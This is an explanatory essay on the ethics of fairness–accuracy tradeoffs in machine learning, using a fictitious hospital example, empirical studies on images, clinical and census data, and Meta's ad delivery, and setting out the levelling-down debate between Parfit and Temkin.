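# Whether it is just to lower a majority group's accuracy to raise a minority group's in machine learning

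## How one model can serve two groups unequally

A predictive model in machine learning is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, for example to judge whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Hospitals, banks and employers usually use a single model for everyone, and it rarely works equally well for all groups. Developers can often change the training so that the model works better for the worst-served group. Sometimes the same change makes it work worse for everyone else, and whether to make the change is then a question of justice as well as engineering.

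One model often has to serve every group, because the law may forbid a separate model for each. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the act is commonly read as barring separate models too. A small group may also have too few cases to train a good model of its own.

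### Measuring performance group by group

The simplest measure is group accuracy, the share of a group's cases that the model gets right. The share it gets wrong is the group's error rate. Training usually uses a finer measure called loss, which grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. Group risk is the average loss over one group's cases. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, group risk equals the group's error rate. Worst-group performance is the accuracy, or another chosen measure, for the group the model serves worst.

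A diagnostic model can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and accuracy counts both mistakes the same way. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags. Since most patients in a typical dataset do not have the disease, accuracy mostly reflects how well the model classifies patients without it.

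A model can seem to serve a group worse when judged by accuracy but better when judged by recall. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and broke down its results on 22,281 test images by patient group. Accuracy was lower for Black patients than overall (0.83 against 0.87), but recall, the share of enlarged hearts the model found, was higher (0.60 against 0.47). The model also raised more false alarms for Black patients.

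A medical imaging model gives each image a score, and the hospital treats every score above a threshold as positive. If one group's scores are higher for both sick and healthy patients, a shared threshold will catch more of its sick patients but also flag more of its healthy ones. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. No model in either hospital showed a statistically significant race difference in how well its scores separated images with a finding from images without. But at the shared threshold, the false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the models in one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models in the other, by a median of 6. Moving the threshold can change a gap like this without retraining, while a gap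 in how well the scores separate the images requires a better model.

Worst-group performance also depends on which groups researchers examine. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort their test images into 15 clusters instead of grouping them by recorded age, sex and race. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, a much wider spread than the 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded groups. One cluster, characterized by men with a high body mass index, had above-average accuracy (0.89) but a recall of 0.10 ± 0.10, meaning the model missed about nine in ten of the enlarged hearts in that cluster.

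### Two senses of "tail"

Researchers often use "tail performance" to mean a model's performance on the cases it handles worst, and the term covers two things that are easy to confuse.

The tail can mean a rare subgroup, or it can mean whatever the model scores lowest on, rare or not. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) uses both senses. Its rare subgroup is blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which models learn to tell blond hair from dark. About 15% of the people in it are blond and only 6% of those are men, so blond men make up less than 1% of the data. For the second sense, the paper uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Every category has the same number of pictures, so none is a minority, and the tail is the ten categories with the lowest accuracy. One standard network got 71.2% of all the images right, but 91.5%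 in its ten best categories and 44.4% in its ten worst.

Both senses apply in work on "long-tailed" image collections, where a few categories have most of the pictures and many have only a handful. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that existing methods typically have below 10% accuracy on the worst category in these collections.

For justice, it matters a good deal whether the tail is a group of people, such as blond men or patients under 40, or a category of photographs. A model can serve people well or badly. But if a new model does better on pictures of otters and worse on pictures of chairs, nobody has given up anything for anybody else, unless particular people depend on a category, as patients with a rare disease depend on a model's accuracy on images of that disease.

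### Why ordinary training favours the larger group

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the numbers inside a model so as to make the average loss over all the training cases as small as possible. Nothing in the procedure refers to groups. But an average over all cases is also an average over groups, weighted by their size. If nine-tenths of the cases come from the majority, then

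overall risk = 0.9 × majority risk + 0.1 × minority risk.

A group that makes up a tenth of the data has a tenth of the weight in a model's overall risk, so cutting the majority's risk by one point lowers overall risk as much as cutting the minority's by nine. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem this way and calls the result "representation disparity", meaning that overall risk is low but risk for some small group is high. One of its examples is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematic errors on minority accents.

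During training, the computer goes through the data in small batches, and each case contributes a gradient, a small push on the model's numbers in the direction that would reduce the loss on that case. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that common image classes supply more images, appear in more batches and so contribute more gradients. Likewise, a larger group of people contributes more gradients than a smaller one, which gives it more weight in training.

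This does harm mainly when the best rule for one group differs from the best rule for the other. If the same rule were best for both, the majority's data would serve the minority as well. Fallah and colleagues give the example of lending, where credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, so a model that predicts well for one group may predict poorly for another. A single model has to be a compromise between the two best rules, and the weights determine which one it is closer to.

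*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with classifiers trained to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. The population was 85.43% white, and the classifier that weighted each group in proportion to its size performed poorly for small and traditionally marginalised groups. However, the Asian and Pacific Islander group was generally among the best served across the classifiers, even though the published shares imply it made up at most 4% of the population.

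Group size therefore cannot fully explain unequal accuracy, and medical data support this. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, measured diagnostic performance by age and sex in three large X-ray collections and concluded that it closely follows each group's share of the data, but their figures fit that conclusion only loosely. They report a balanced error rate, which is the average of the rates of missed findings and false alarms and would be 0.5 for coin-flipping. For patients under 40, it was 0.470, 0.473 and 0.493 in collections where they made up 6.3%, 19.1% and 31.8% of the images. At the thresholds used, the error rate was no lower even when the group's share was five times as large. Women made up 52.9% of one collection, yet the model had a higher error rate for them than for men (0.264 against 0.230). Harder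 cases, poorer labels or a badly placed threshold could each produce such a gap in a group of any size.

A model's accuracy can differ between groups even when their cases are otherwise identical. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. The study found ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups when the models received basic instructions, and none when the instructions had them reason step by step. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of instruction.

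The explanation based on weights needs another qualification for large neural networks, which can often fit every training case, including the minority's. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on CelebA, where blond men, the smallest of four groups, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. After ordinary training, accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, but on new images it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Training had not visibly traded one group's accuracy for another's. Instead, what the network learned failed to carry over to new cases from one group. When a group has few examples, there is less to stop a network from relying on a shortcut that works for most people. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that kept the network from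 fitting everything, the tradeoff appeared in the training data as well, with accuracy of 95.7% on average and 40.4% in the worst group. So the weights matter most directly when a model cannot fit all its training cases, but even when it can, scarce data can make it less accurate on new cases from the small group.

An accuracy gap can also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service whose owner regularly retrains its model on data from current users. People who get bad predictions tend to leave, so their group makes up less of the data and counts for less in the next round of training. In one of their simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and users quit in proportion to the errors they experienced. After 500 rounds, hardly any data came from one of the groups.

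Developers can choose weights that differ from the groups' shares of the population. Fallah and colleagues note that when 90% of the population belongs to one group, 0.9 is the natural weight for it, but that someone building a model for patients or job applicants might raise the smaller group's weight, even until both groups have a weight of 0.5. Any of these weights works mathematically, and the choice between them reflects a view of how much an error in one group matters compared with an error in the other.

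### Five models for 10,000 patients

In a fictitious example, a hospital is choosing among five models to diagnose a disease in 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority group. Missed diseases and false alarms count equally as errors.

| Model | Accuracy, majority/minority (%) | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95/75 | 450 | 250 | 700 |
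| B | 93/85 | 630 | 150 | 780 |
| C | 86/86 | 1,260 | 140 | 1,400 |
| D | 75/75 | 2,250 | 250 | 2,500 |
| E | 95/80 | 450 | 200 | 650 |

Model E needs extra money or computing, while the other four all need the same amount. If E is unavailable, training that minimises total errors will produce A, which has a gap of 20 percentage points. B narrows the gap to 8 points. C closes it, but is much less accurate for the majority and only slightly more accurate than B for the minority. D also closes it, but its accuracy for minority patients is the same as A's. Moving from A to D benefits nobody, so D lies off what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no available alternative beats for one group while doing at least as well for the other.

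The move from A to B is the hard case. It lowers the minority's error rate from 25% to 15% and raises the majority's from 5% to 7%, so the majority is still better served. Errors fall by 100 among minority patients and rise by 180 among majority patients, for a total increase of 80. The figures for each group are net, since a new model will also correct some old errors in the majority and introduce some new ones in the minority.

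Size-weighted training will not favour B over A unless the minority's tenth of the data gets more than a sixth of the total weight, which means counting each error in a minority patient as more than 1.8 errors in majority patients. With equal weights for the two groups, B comes out ahead of all the others, including E. But a developer who chooses equal weights is assuming that it is just to impose 180 errors on majority patients to spare minority patients 100, and would still need to explain what about those 100 errors makes this just.

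If all that mattered were the number of errors, the answer would be no. Political philosophers have proposed several reasons why the number might not be all that matters. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, brought many of them to the attention of computer scientists, asking among other things whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of some benefit or keeping harm to the least advantaged as small as possible. Four principles bear directly on the example:

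- Egalitarianism, in the sense that matters here, holds that inequality between people or groups is in itself bad or unjust.
- Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst-off party is best off, and writers on machine learning usually trace it to the philosopher John Rawls.
- Prioritarianism holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it.
- Sufficientarianism holds that what matters most is that everyone reaches some set minimum.

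The technical literature sometimes confuses helping the worst-off group with making groups equal. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods, introduces "Rawlsian fairness" as the aim of improving the position of the least advantaged group, which is maximin. But its formula minimises the variance of average benefit across groups, which is a measure of equality. Two groups with equally bad service therefore get the same perfect score as two groups with equally good service.

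## Exchanges between groups and losses that help nobody

If we measure fairness by the gap in accuracy between groups, switching from model A to either B or D counts as progress, and D counts as the bigger improvement. But only the switch to B helps any patients, namely those in the minority. To see this difference, one has to compare the models' accuracy for each group.

One model dominates another if it serves at least one group better and no group worse. The Pareto frontier is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applies this idea to group risk and describes a model on the frontier as doing "no unnecessary harm", because any available model with lower risk for one group has higher risk for another.

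Without E, models A, B and C are all on the frontier, and each dominates D. Adding E removes A from the frontier, because E is just as accurate for the majority and more accurate for the minority. B stays on the frontier because it is more accurate for the minority than E.

A model can be on the frontier even if it helps one group slightly and harms the other far more. C is on the frontier, although moving from B to C adds 630 errors among majority patients and prevents only 10 among minority patients. A developer who chooses a model on the frontier avoids losses that help nobody, but still has to decide which of those models is just.

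### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Example (majority/minority accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement for all | Does not lose | Does not lose, and at least one group gains | A to E (95/75 to 95/80) |
| Transfer | Loses | Gains because of that loss, or the reverse | A to B (95/75 to 93/85) |
| Levelling down | Loses | Stays the same | A to D (95/75 to 75/75) |
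| Loss for all | Loses | Loses | A to a model with 92/73 |

Many writers also use "levelling down" for cases where both groups lose but the gap narrows. Moving from A to a model with 92/73 would qualify, since the gap shrinks from 20 points to 19. The distinction matters little for justice, because no patient gets a better diagnosis in either case. Philosophers have long argued over whether equality could make such a loss good in any respect.

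An improvement for all patients can still require extra money or computing, as E does, and somebody has to provide it. E also doubles the number of majority errors that B adds for each minority error it prevents, from 1.8 to 3.6, because E has already removed 50 of the minority's errors without adding any to the majority's.

A change is a transfer only to the extent that one group's loss makes another group's gain possible. Suppose the hospital replaced A with a model that had 90% accuracy for the majority and 85% for the minority. Majority errors would rise by 450. But B achieves the same 85% for the minority with only 180 extra majority errors, so the other 270 help nobody. The change combines a transfer with some levelling down, but someone who saw only the figures before and after would mistake all of it for a transfer.

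Knowing how much of a loss was necessary therefore requires knowing which other models were available, and nobody ever sees the whole frontier of a real system. A developer can prove that a model is off the frontier by producing a better one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is on it.

Some researchers instead compare a new model with a fixed starting point. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) requires that no group's risk be higher than under ordinary training. B is on the frontier but fails this requirement, because majority patients do worse than under A. A model with 95/77 would pass, but it would be off the frontier if E were available.

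### When one group's gain has to cost another

The question of justice is hard because groups cannot always gain together, and Martinez and colleagues show exactly when they cannot. They consider a model that gives a probability, for example of disease. One of the losses they study is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. They assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, so any remaining conflict comes from the groups themselves and not from poor training.

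For patients with a given set of features x, the best shared prediction is then a weighted mix of the true probabilities in the two groups:

prediction(x) = [w₁ f₁(x) p₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x) p₂(x)] / [w₁ f₁(x) + w₂ f₂(x)]

Here w is a group's weight in training, f(x) is how common the features x are in that group, and p(x) is the share of the group's patients with those features who have the disease. Each group's risk has two parts. One is noise, the error that would remain even if the model predicted the group's own true probability. The other is the squared gap between that probability and the shared prediction. Changing the weights affects only the squared gap.

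Suppose a combination of symptoms is equally common in both groups, but 80% of majority patients with it have the disease and only 40% of minority patients do. With weights of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the best shared prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. The squared gap between this prediction and the group's actual rate is 0.0016 for the majority and 0.1296 for the minority, 81 times as large. With equal weights, the prediction is 0.60 and the squared gap is 0.04 for both groups. As long as both groups must get the same prediction, any move from 0.76 towards 0.40 makes it more accurate for the minority and less accurate for the majority, however the model is trained.

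Equal weights, however, do not give the groups equal risk. The noise is 0.16 for the majority and 0.24 for the minority, because an outcome that happens 40% of the time is harder to predict than one that happens 80% of the time. At a prediction of 0.60, total risk is 0.20 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority. The two are equal, at 0.25, only when the prediction is 0.50, which requires reducing the majority's weight to a quarter of the total.

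The conflict disappears if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the features capture everything relevant, so that patients with the same features have the same chance of disease whichever group they belong to. The second is that the features reveal the group, so that hardly any combination of features occurs in both groups and the formula gives each group something close to its own true probability. Where the law allows, the hospital could meet the second condition by adding group membership to the features. A better blood test might meet the first, so a transfer that is unavoidable with today's data may become avoidable with better data. Majority patients could reasonably ask whether the hospital should have collected that data.

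Even when the groups' interests don't conflict, their risks can differ because the noise can differ. Requiring equal risk then moves the model off the frontier. Suppose the example is changed so that, among patients with the symptoms, 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority have the disease. The minority's risk is lowest when the model predicts 0.60, which gives the minority a risk of 0.24 and the majority 0.18. To make the risks equal, the model would have to predict 0.50, which raises the minority's risk by 0.01 and the majority's by 0.07, to 0.25 for both.

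Martinez and colleagues prove in general that no group has lower risk under a model with equal risk for all groups than under the minimax model, which is the model on the frontier whose worst-group risk is lowest (maximin applied to risk instead of accuracy). Because all groups have the same risk under the equal-risk model, that risk is also its worst-group risk. The minimax model's worst-group risk cannot be higher, so none of its groups can have a higher risk either. Someone who still wants equality can start from the minimax model and deliberately make it worse for the groups that are ahead. In the last example, that means raising the majority's risk from 0.18 to 0.24, which is pure levelling down but still leaves both groups better off than a prediction of 0.50 would.

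Martinez and colleagues also found large transfers in practice. They trained networks on clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die, and formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. A network trained in the ordinary way was right for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% in the worst-served group. Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%. Because the groups depended partly on the outcome, much of this change probably came from accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed deaths, and no patient could have known beforehand which group they would be in. When the researchers then adjusted the minimax model to make accuracy more equal, overall accuracy fell further, to 72.4%, and the worst group's accuracy was about the same, at 72.0%.

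The gains and losses can also be tiny. Minimax training of a simple model on census income data lowered accuracy for women from 92.3% to 91.9% and raised it for men from 80.5% to 81.0%. These changes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Men were the larger group in that data and also the one with lower accuracy.

### Fairness methods that miss the frontier

Researchers who designed fairness methods usually described them as trading some accuracy in the better-performing groups for gains in the worse-performing ones. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) tested whether this happened in image recognition and found that it mostly did not.

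The researchers trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs or a smile, in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and compared results for people with and without the label "male". They tested seven existing fairness methods, and all seven lowered accuracy for the worse-served group compared with ordinary training on a matching network. The table shows three of these methods and the researchers' own, g-SMOTE, which adds synthetic faces to the training data.

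| Training | Accuracy, better/worse-served group (%) | Recall, better/worse-served group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first network | 94.46/90.14 | 73.88/61.34 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 94.42/87.86 | 56.11/52.34 |
| g-SMOTE | 94.59/90.35 | 73.43/58.32 |
| Ordinary, second network | 93.85/91.44 | 80.89/72.92 |
| FairMixup | 90.42/86.36 | 47.85/44.27 |
| Ordinary, third network | 93.66/89.52 | 72.29/57.09 |
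| Domain-independent training | 93.04/88.93 | 75.61/66.05 |

The penalty shrank the gap in recall from 12.5 points to 3.8, but recall fell in both groups, by 18 points in the better-served one and 9 in the worse-served one. FairMixup, which uses blends of images from the two groups, also made both groups worse off. It more than halved the recall gap, but the resulting model missed over half the true cases in each group.

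Zietlow and colleagues say in summary that the best-served groups lost the most, but this describes their results for recall better than those for accuracy. Under the penalty, the better-served group lost 0.04 points of accuracy and the worse-served group lost 2.28, so the accuracy gap widened while the recall gap closed. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final layer in the network, raised recall for both groups but lowered accuracy for both. Whether this was an improvement or a loss for both groups depends on how much worse it is to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm.

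Zietlow and colleagues base their explanation on the network's near-perfect fit to its training images, which Sagawa and colleagues had also found on CelebA. If the network makes no errors on those images, it has no gap between groups there, and a penalty on the gap has nothing to correct. The penalty can still shrink the gap on new images by making the network worse in general, because a network that guesses at random has equal recall for every group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods may do this by adding noise to the training, but did not show it directly.

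This explanation suggests that better generalisation is the remedy, and the synthetic faces did raise accuracy slightly for both groups, although they lowered recall. The researchers did find real transfers when they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute in question. Adding synthetic faces for whichever group was doing worst at the time raised worst-group accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06% and lowered average accuracy from 87.37% to 85.77%. So the exchange that Zietlow and colleagues did not find in most methods can occur in large networks, but only when a method targets the worst group's results on new cases.

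The problem occurs in medical imaging as well as in celebrity photographs. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on classifiers for scarce data, cites a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues in which methods meant to equalise performance between groups made performance worse for every group.

### Why equal rates pull the better-served group down

The CelebA networks lost accuracy because the methods suited them poorly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down can also happen when a method works as intended. A rule that requires equal recall does not specify how high recall should be, so 30% in both groups satisfies it as well as 90% in both. Developers choose the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that satisfy the rule, and that choice tends to lower performance for the better-served group.

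Suppose that recall is 80% in one group and 60% in the other. One way to equalise recall is to raise the lower figure to 80% by flagging more patients in that group. The first few changes reduce accuracy only slightly, because they affect borderline patients. Later changes affect patients the model confidently classed as healthy, and most of those will be false alarms. Accuracy falls less if borderline cases are changed in both groups, flagging more patients in one and fewer in the other, until recall is equal at somewhere between 60% and 80%. This gives the highest overall accuracy possible with equal recall, but some sick patients in the better-served group who would have been diagnosed before are now missed.

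Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients with borderline scores, which catches more cancers but brings more false alarms. If a gap in recall remains after the hospital has flagged as many as it thinks acceptable, it can close the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. This second step does nothing for Black patients, and it delays treatment for the reclassified patients who have cancer.

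The researchers looked for this pattern in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on census income data with three fairness measures, after making the model flexible enough to treat men and women differently. Each time, the relevant rate rose for the group that was behind and fell for the group that was ahead. In an example from AI Fairness 360, women also gained and men lost.

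Mittelstadt and colleagues do not say whether these apparent transfers are in fact levelling down, and the results do not show whether women could have gained as much without men losing. Published results are often even less informative, since papers commonly report overall accuracy and the gap in recall. A reader cannot work out from those two numbers whether recall rose or fell in either group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require recall or another rate to reach a floor in every group and so give no reason to lower a rate that is already above it.

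### What later tests found

Since 2025, researchers have tested more methods on more kinds of data, with more mixed results. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight fairness methods to 44 prediction tasks using tabular data, meaning records such as a person's age, income and debts. Hospitals and banks use such data more often than photographs of faces. Depending on the method, recall rose strongly for the disadvantaged group in 21.9% to 87.5% of the tasks and fell strongly for the advantaged group in 25.0% to 62.5%. Methods that narrowed the gap more also tended to produce bigger gains for the disadvantaged group and bigger losses for the advantaged group.

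Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, but another of their experiments suggests that much of the loss was unnecessary. When they applied the best available method only to the disadvantaged group, that group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The disadvantaged group's gain therefore did not depend on the advantaged group's loss, which was largely levelling down rather than a transfer. However, the share of people receiving a favourable decision rose by 0.01 on average. A bank with a fixed sum to lend would have to offset that rise by turning down other applicants, which would be a real transfer.

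Fairness methods can also lower accuracy for everyone on tabular data. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested fairness methods on predictions about income, employment, health coverage and moving house from US census data. One method sets a separate threshold for each group so that recall and false positive rates both match across groups. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served combination.

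Tomar attributes this to the requirement that both rates match across groups. The method cannot perform better for any group than is possible for the group that is hardest to predict, so it has to lower performance for the others. In the cases where the method narrowed a gap, accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary training only 1.7% of the time, so a careful auditor would rarely have approved the result. The other methods tested, which reweight or mix the training data, harmed subgroups no more than rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed did.

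For images, Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven datasets, but first tuned ordinary training thoroughly, trying different settings and choosing a model that came close to the best accuracy seen for each group. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not clearly beat it. A combination of data augmentation techniques, which train the model on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed the gaps between groups without lowering accuracy. This suggests that some older studies compared their methods with models well short of the frontier. A hospital with such a model can still improve it for some patients without making it worse for others, so it does not yet have to choose between groups.

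Penalties on unfairness still often move models off the frontier, even when the models are not large networks. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict employment from three samples of US census data, and gradually increased a penalty for unfairness. In all three samples, the resulting models moved well away from the frontier for men and women, so other models would have served one sex better without serving the other worse.

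The hospital example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose training minimises total errors plus 100 for each percentage point of gap. Model A scores 700 + 2,000 = 2,700, and D scores 2,500 + 0 = 2,500. D has the lower score, although it is worse for the majority and no better for the minority. (B and C would score lower still, but a developer may not have found them.) If training instead minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors, D can never score lower than A with any positive weights.

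Tanji and colleagues base their method on this fact. It searches over group weights for the model that does best on a chosen fairness measure, so it considers only models on the frontier. Minimax training also stays on the frontier when the group losses have a suitable mathematical shape, though ties can be a problem. For example, A and D have the same worst-group accuracy, so a rule based only on the worst-served group cannot distinguish between them. Martinez and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring in their definition that the model be on the frontier.

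### Housing ads on Facebook and Instagram

A legal settlement has brought the same problem into online advertising. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case in which the US Department of Justice had accused it of discrimination in housing ads. Meta agreed to make the mix of people who see each ad more like the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system does this by adjusting the bids it makes on an advertiser's behalf, so that an ad wins more views in one group or fewer in another. The groups here receive exposure to an opportunity rather than an accurate prediction, but the four kinds of change apply in the same way.

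Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for 24 hours each, with a budget of $20 per ad, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta's system would apply to it. The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, more than 10% of the unlabelled ad's views would have had to move between racial groups to match the eligible audience, compared with less than 10% for the ad labelled as housing.

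However, the ads under Meta's system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of ads for a hair product, which would normally have gone mostly to Black women. In four pairs, both groups compared (Black and white users, or women and men) saw less of the ad. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it without a corresponding gain for the other. Six pairs of $20 ads are a small sample, and the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have affected individual results.

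The settlement allows this because it sets targets for the proportions of views but not for the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes.

They also tried the much simpler approach of splitting the $20 into four equal budgets for Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of cases, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Meta's system was therefore off the frontier, and at least part of the lost exposure was avoidable. The researchers compared split budgets only with Meta's system, so they did not show whether any group would lose exposure relative to ads with no correction.

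A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests why a platform might level down. When other ads competed strongly for the same users, the most profitable way to satisfy a parity rule was to show the important ads less often to the better-off group. Requiring the platform to show those ads as many times in total as before prevented this and ensured that at least one group benefited. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar requirement for Meta. It would shift some of the burden of balancing the audience from users and advertisers to the platform.

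## Whether equality alone can justify a loss

Someone might defend a change in training that lowers one group's accuracy and helps nobody, on the grounds that it makes the groups equal. Model D diagnoses both groups with 75% accuracy, so people who value equality for its own sake may consider it better than Model A in one respect. Philosophers usually discuss such cases in terms of income, health or happiness, but their arguments also apply to the hospital as long as more accurate diagnosis makes patients better off.

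### The objection, premise by premise

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the levelling-down objection its name. He directed it at telic egalitarians, who think that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse. Applied to the hospital, the objection has four premises:

1. Inequality between people is bad in itself.
2. If so, D is better than A in one respect, because A serves the two groups unequally and D serves them equally.
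3. D is better than A for nobody.
4. Nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

The first two premises imply that D is better than A in one respect, and the last two imply that it is better in none. At least one premise must be false, and people who press the objection say it is the first. In Parfit's example, if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even if it gave sight to no one. He adds that telic egalitarians can agree that this would be wrong, so the objector has to claim that nothing about it would be good.

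Premise 2 is hard to dispute. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) treats equality as a kind of fairness and objects to inequality when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Minority patients did not choose to be scarce in the training data, so the gap under A is bad on his view too.

Premise 3 needs more care, because A and D could misdiagnose different sets of 250 minority patients, in which case D would be better for some of them. Suppose instead that they misdiagnose the same 250, and that D repeats all of A's majority errors and adds 1,800 more. Then the only change for minority patients is that other people do worse. Parfit holds that it is not bad for someone that strangers are better off, though it is bad for her that she is not that well off herself. A minority patient whose disease the model misses gains nothing when it also misses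 a majority patient's disease.

The premise that nobody gains can fail where people compete. If an employer with a fixed number of jobs uses a model that recognises qualified applicants more reliably when they belong to the majority, making it less reliable for the majority may transfer some jobs to minority applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be fair when people compete for something scarce, such as funding for college sports. They think it is usually inappropriate in cancer screening, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing away from another's. According to Temkin, the philosopher John Broome avoids the objection by counting equality and justice as part of what is good for people.

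### Whether an outcome can be better when nobody gains

Temkin rejects premise 4, which he calls "the Slogan". In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* and elsewhere, he argues that the levelling down objection gets much of its force from the Slogan. His counterexample is a world in which vicious sinners fare better than saints. Most people think this is bad in some respect, even if giving the sinners what they deserve would not make the saints better off. If they are right, a world where the sinners fare worse is better in one respect, though it is better for nobody.

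Parfit leaves out the comparison with saints because he thinks it comes too close to assuming that inequality is bad. He asks only whether it would be better if murderers got the punishment they deserved, even if this helped no one. Anyone who says yes must give up premise 4. Parfit says no, because he thinks that deserving to suffer would require a kind of free will that makes no sense. But he notes that the punishment's failure to help anyone would not have been reason enough to say no.

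Temkin also gives an example about equality itself, in which a few people happen to find rare berries that make them immortal. Everyone else lives as long as before, yet a child who has to die when her friend does not could rightly complain that this is unfair. The equivalent in the hospital is a move from D to A, which gives 1,800 majority patients a correct diagnosis and leaves the minority's 250 errors in place. On Temkin's view, that improvement is bad in one respect, though it may still be worth making.

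These examples make premise 4 hard to accept as a general rule, but they do not establish premise 1. A person can believe that murderers deserve punishment and still see nothing good in D. The complaint about the berries is also most naturally read as a request for more berries, and a minority patient who complains about A is presumably asking for a better diagnosis, which D does not provide. The objector does not need premise 4 either. Parfit finds premise 4 less convincing than the judgement about levelling down that people use it to support, so someone could drop it and still find the eyesight example absurd. He concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

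### Better in one respect and worse overall

Temkin says that any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, who values other things besides equality. A pluralist can say that D is better than A in one respect but worse overall. For example, Temkin thinks a world in which only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one in which everyone is, but he would not blind anybody.

Parfit divides pluralists into Strong Egalitarians, who think that levelling down can sometimes make things better overall, and Moderates, who think that the loss always outweighs the gain in equality. He shows that Moderates can still care a good deal about equality, because levelling down can remove a large inequality only by imposing a large loss. For example, a Moderate prefers a society with half its people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100. But a Moderate can also prefer everyone at 100 to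 half at 70 and half at 200, even though the unequal society has the higher total.

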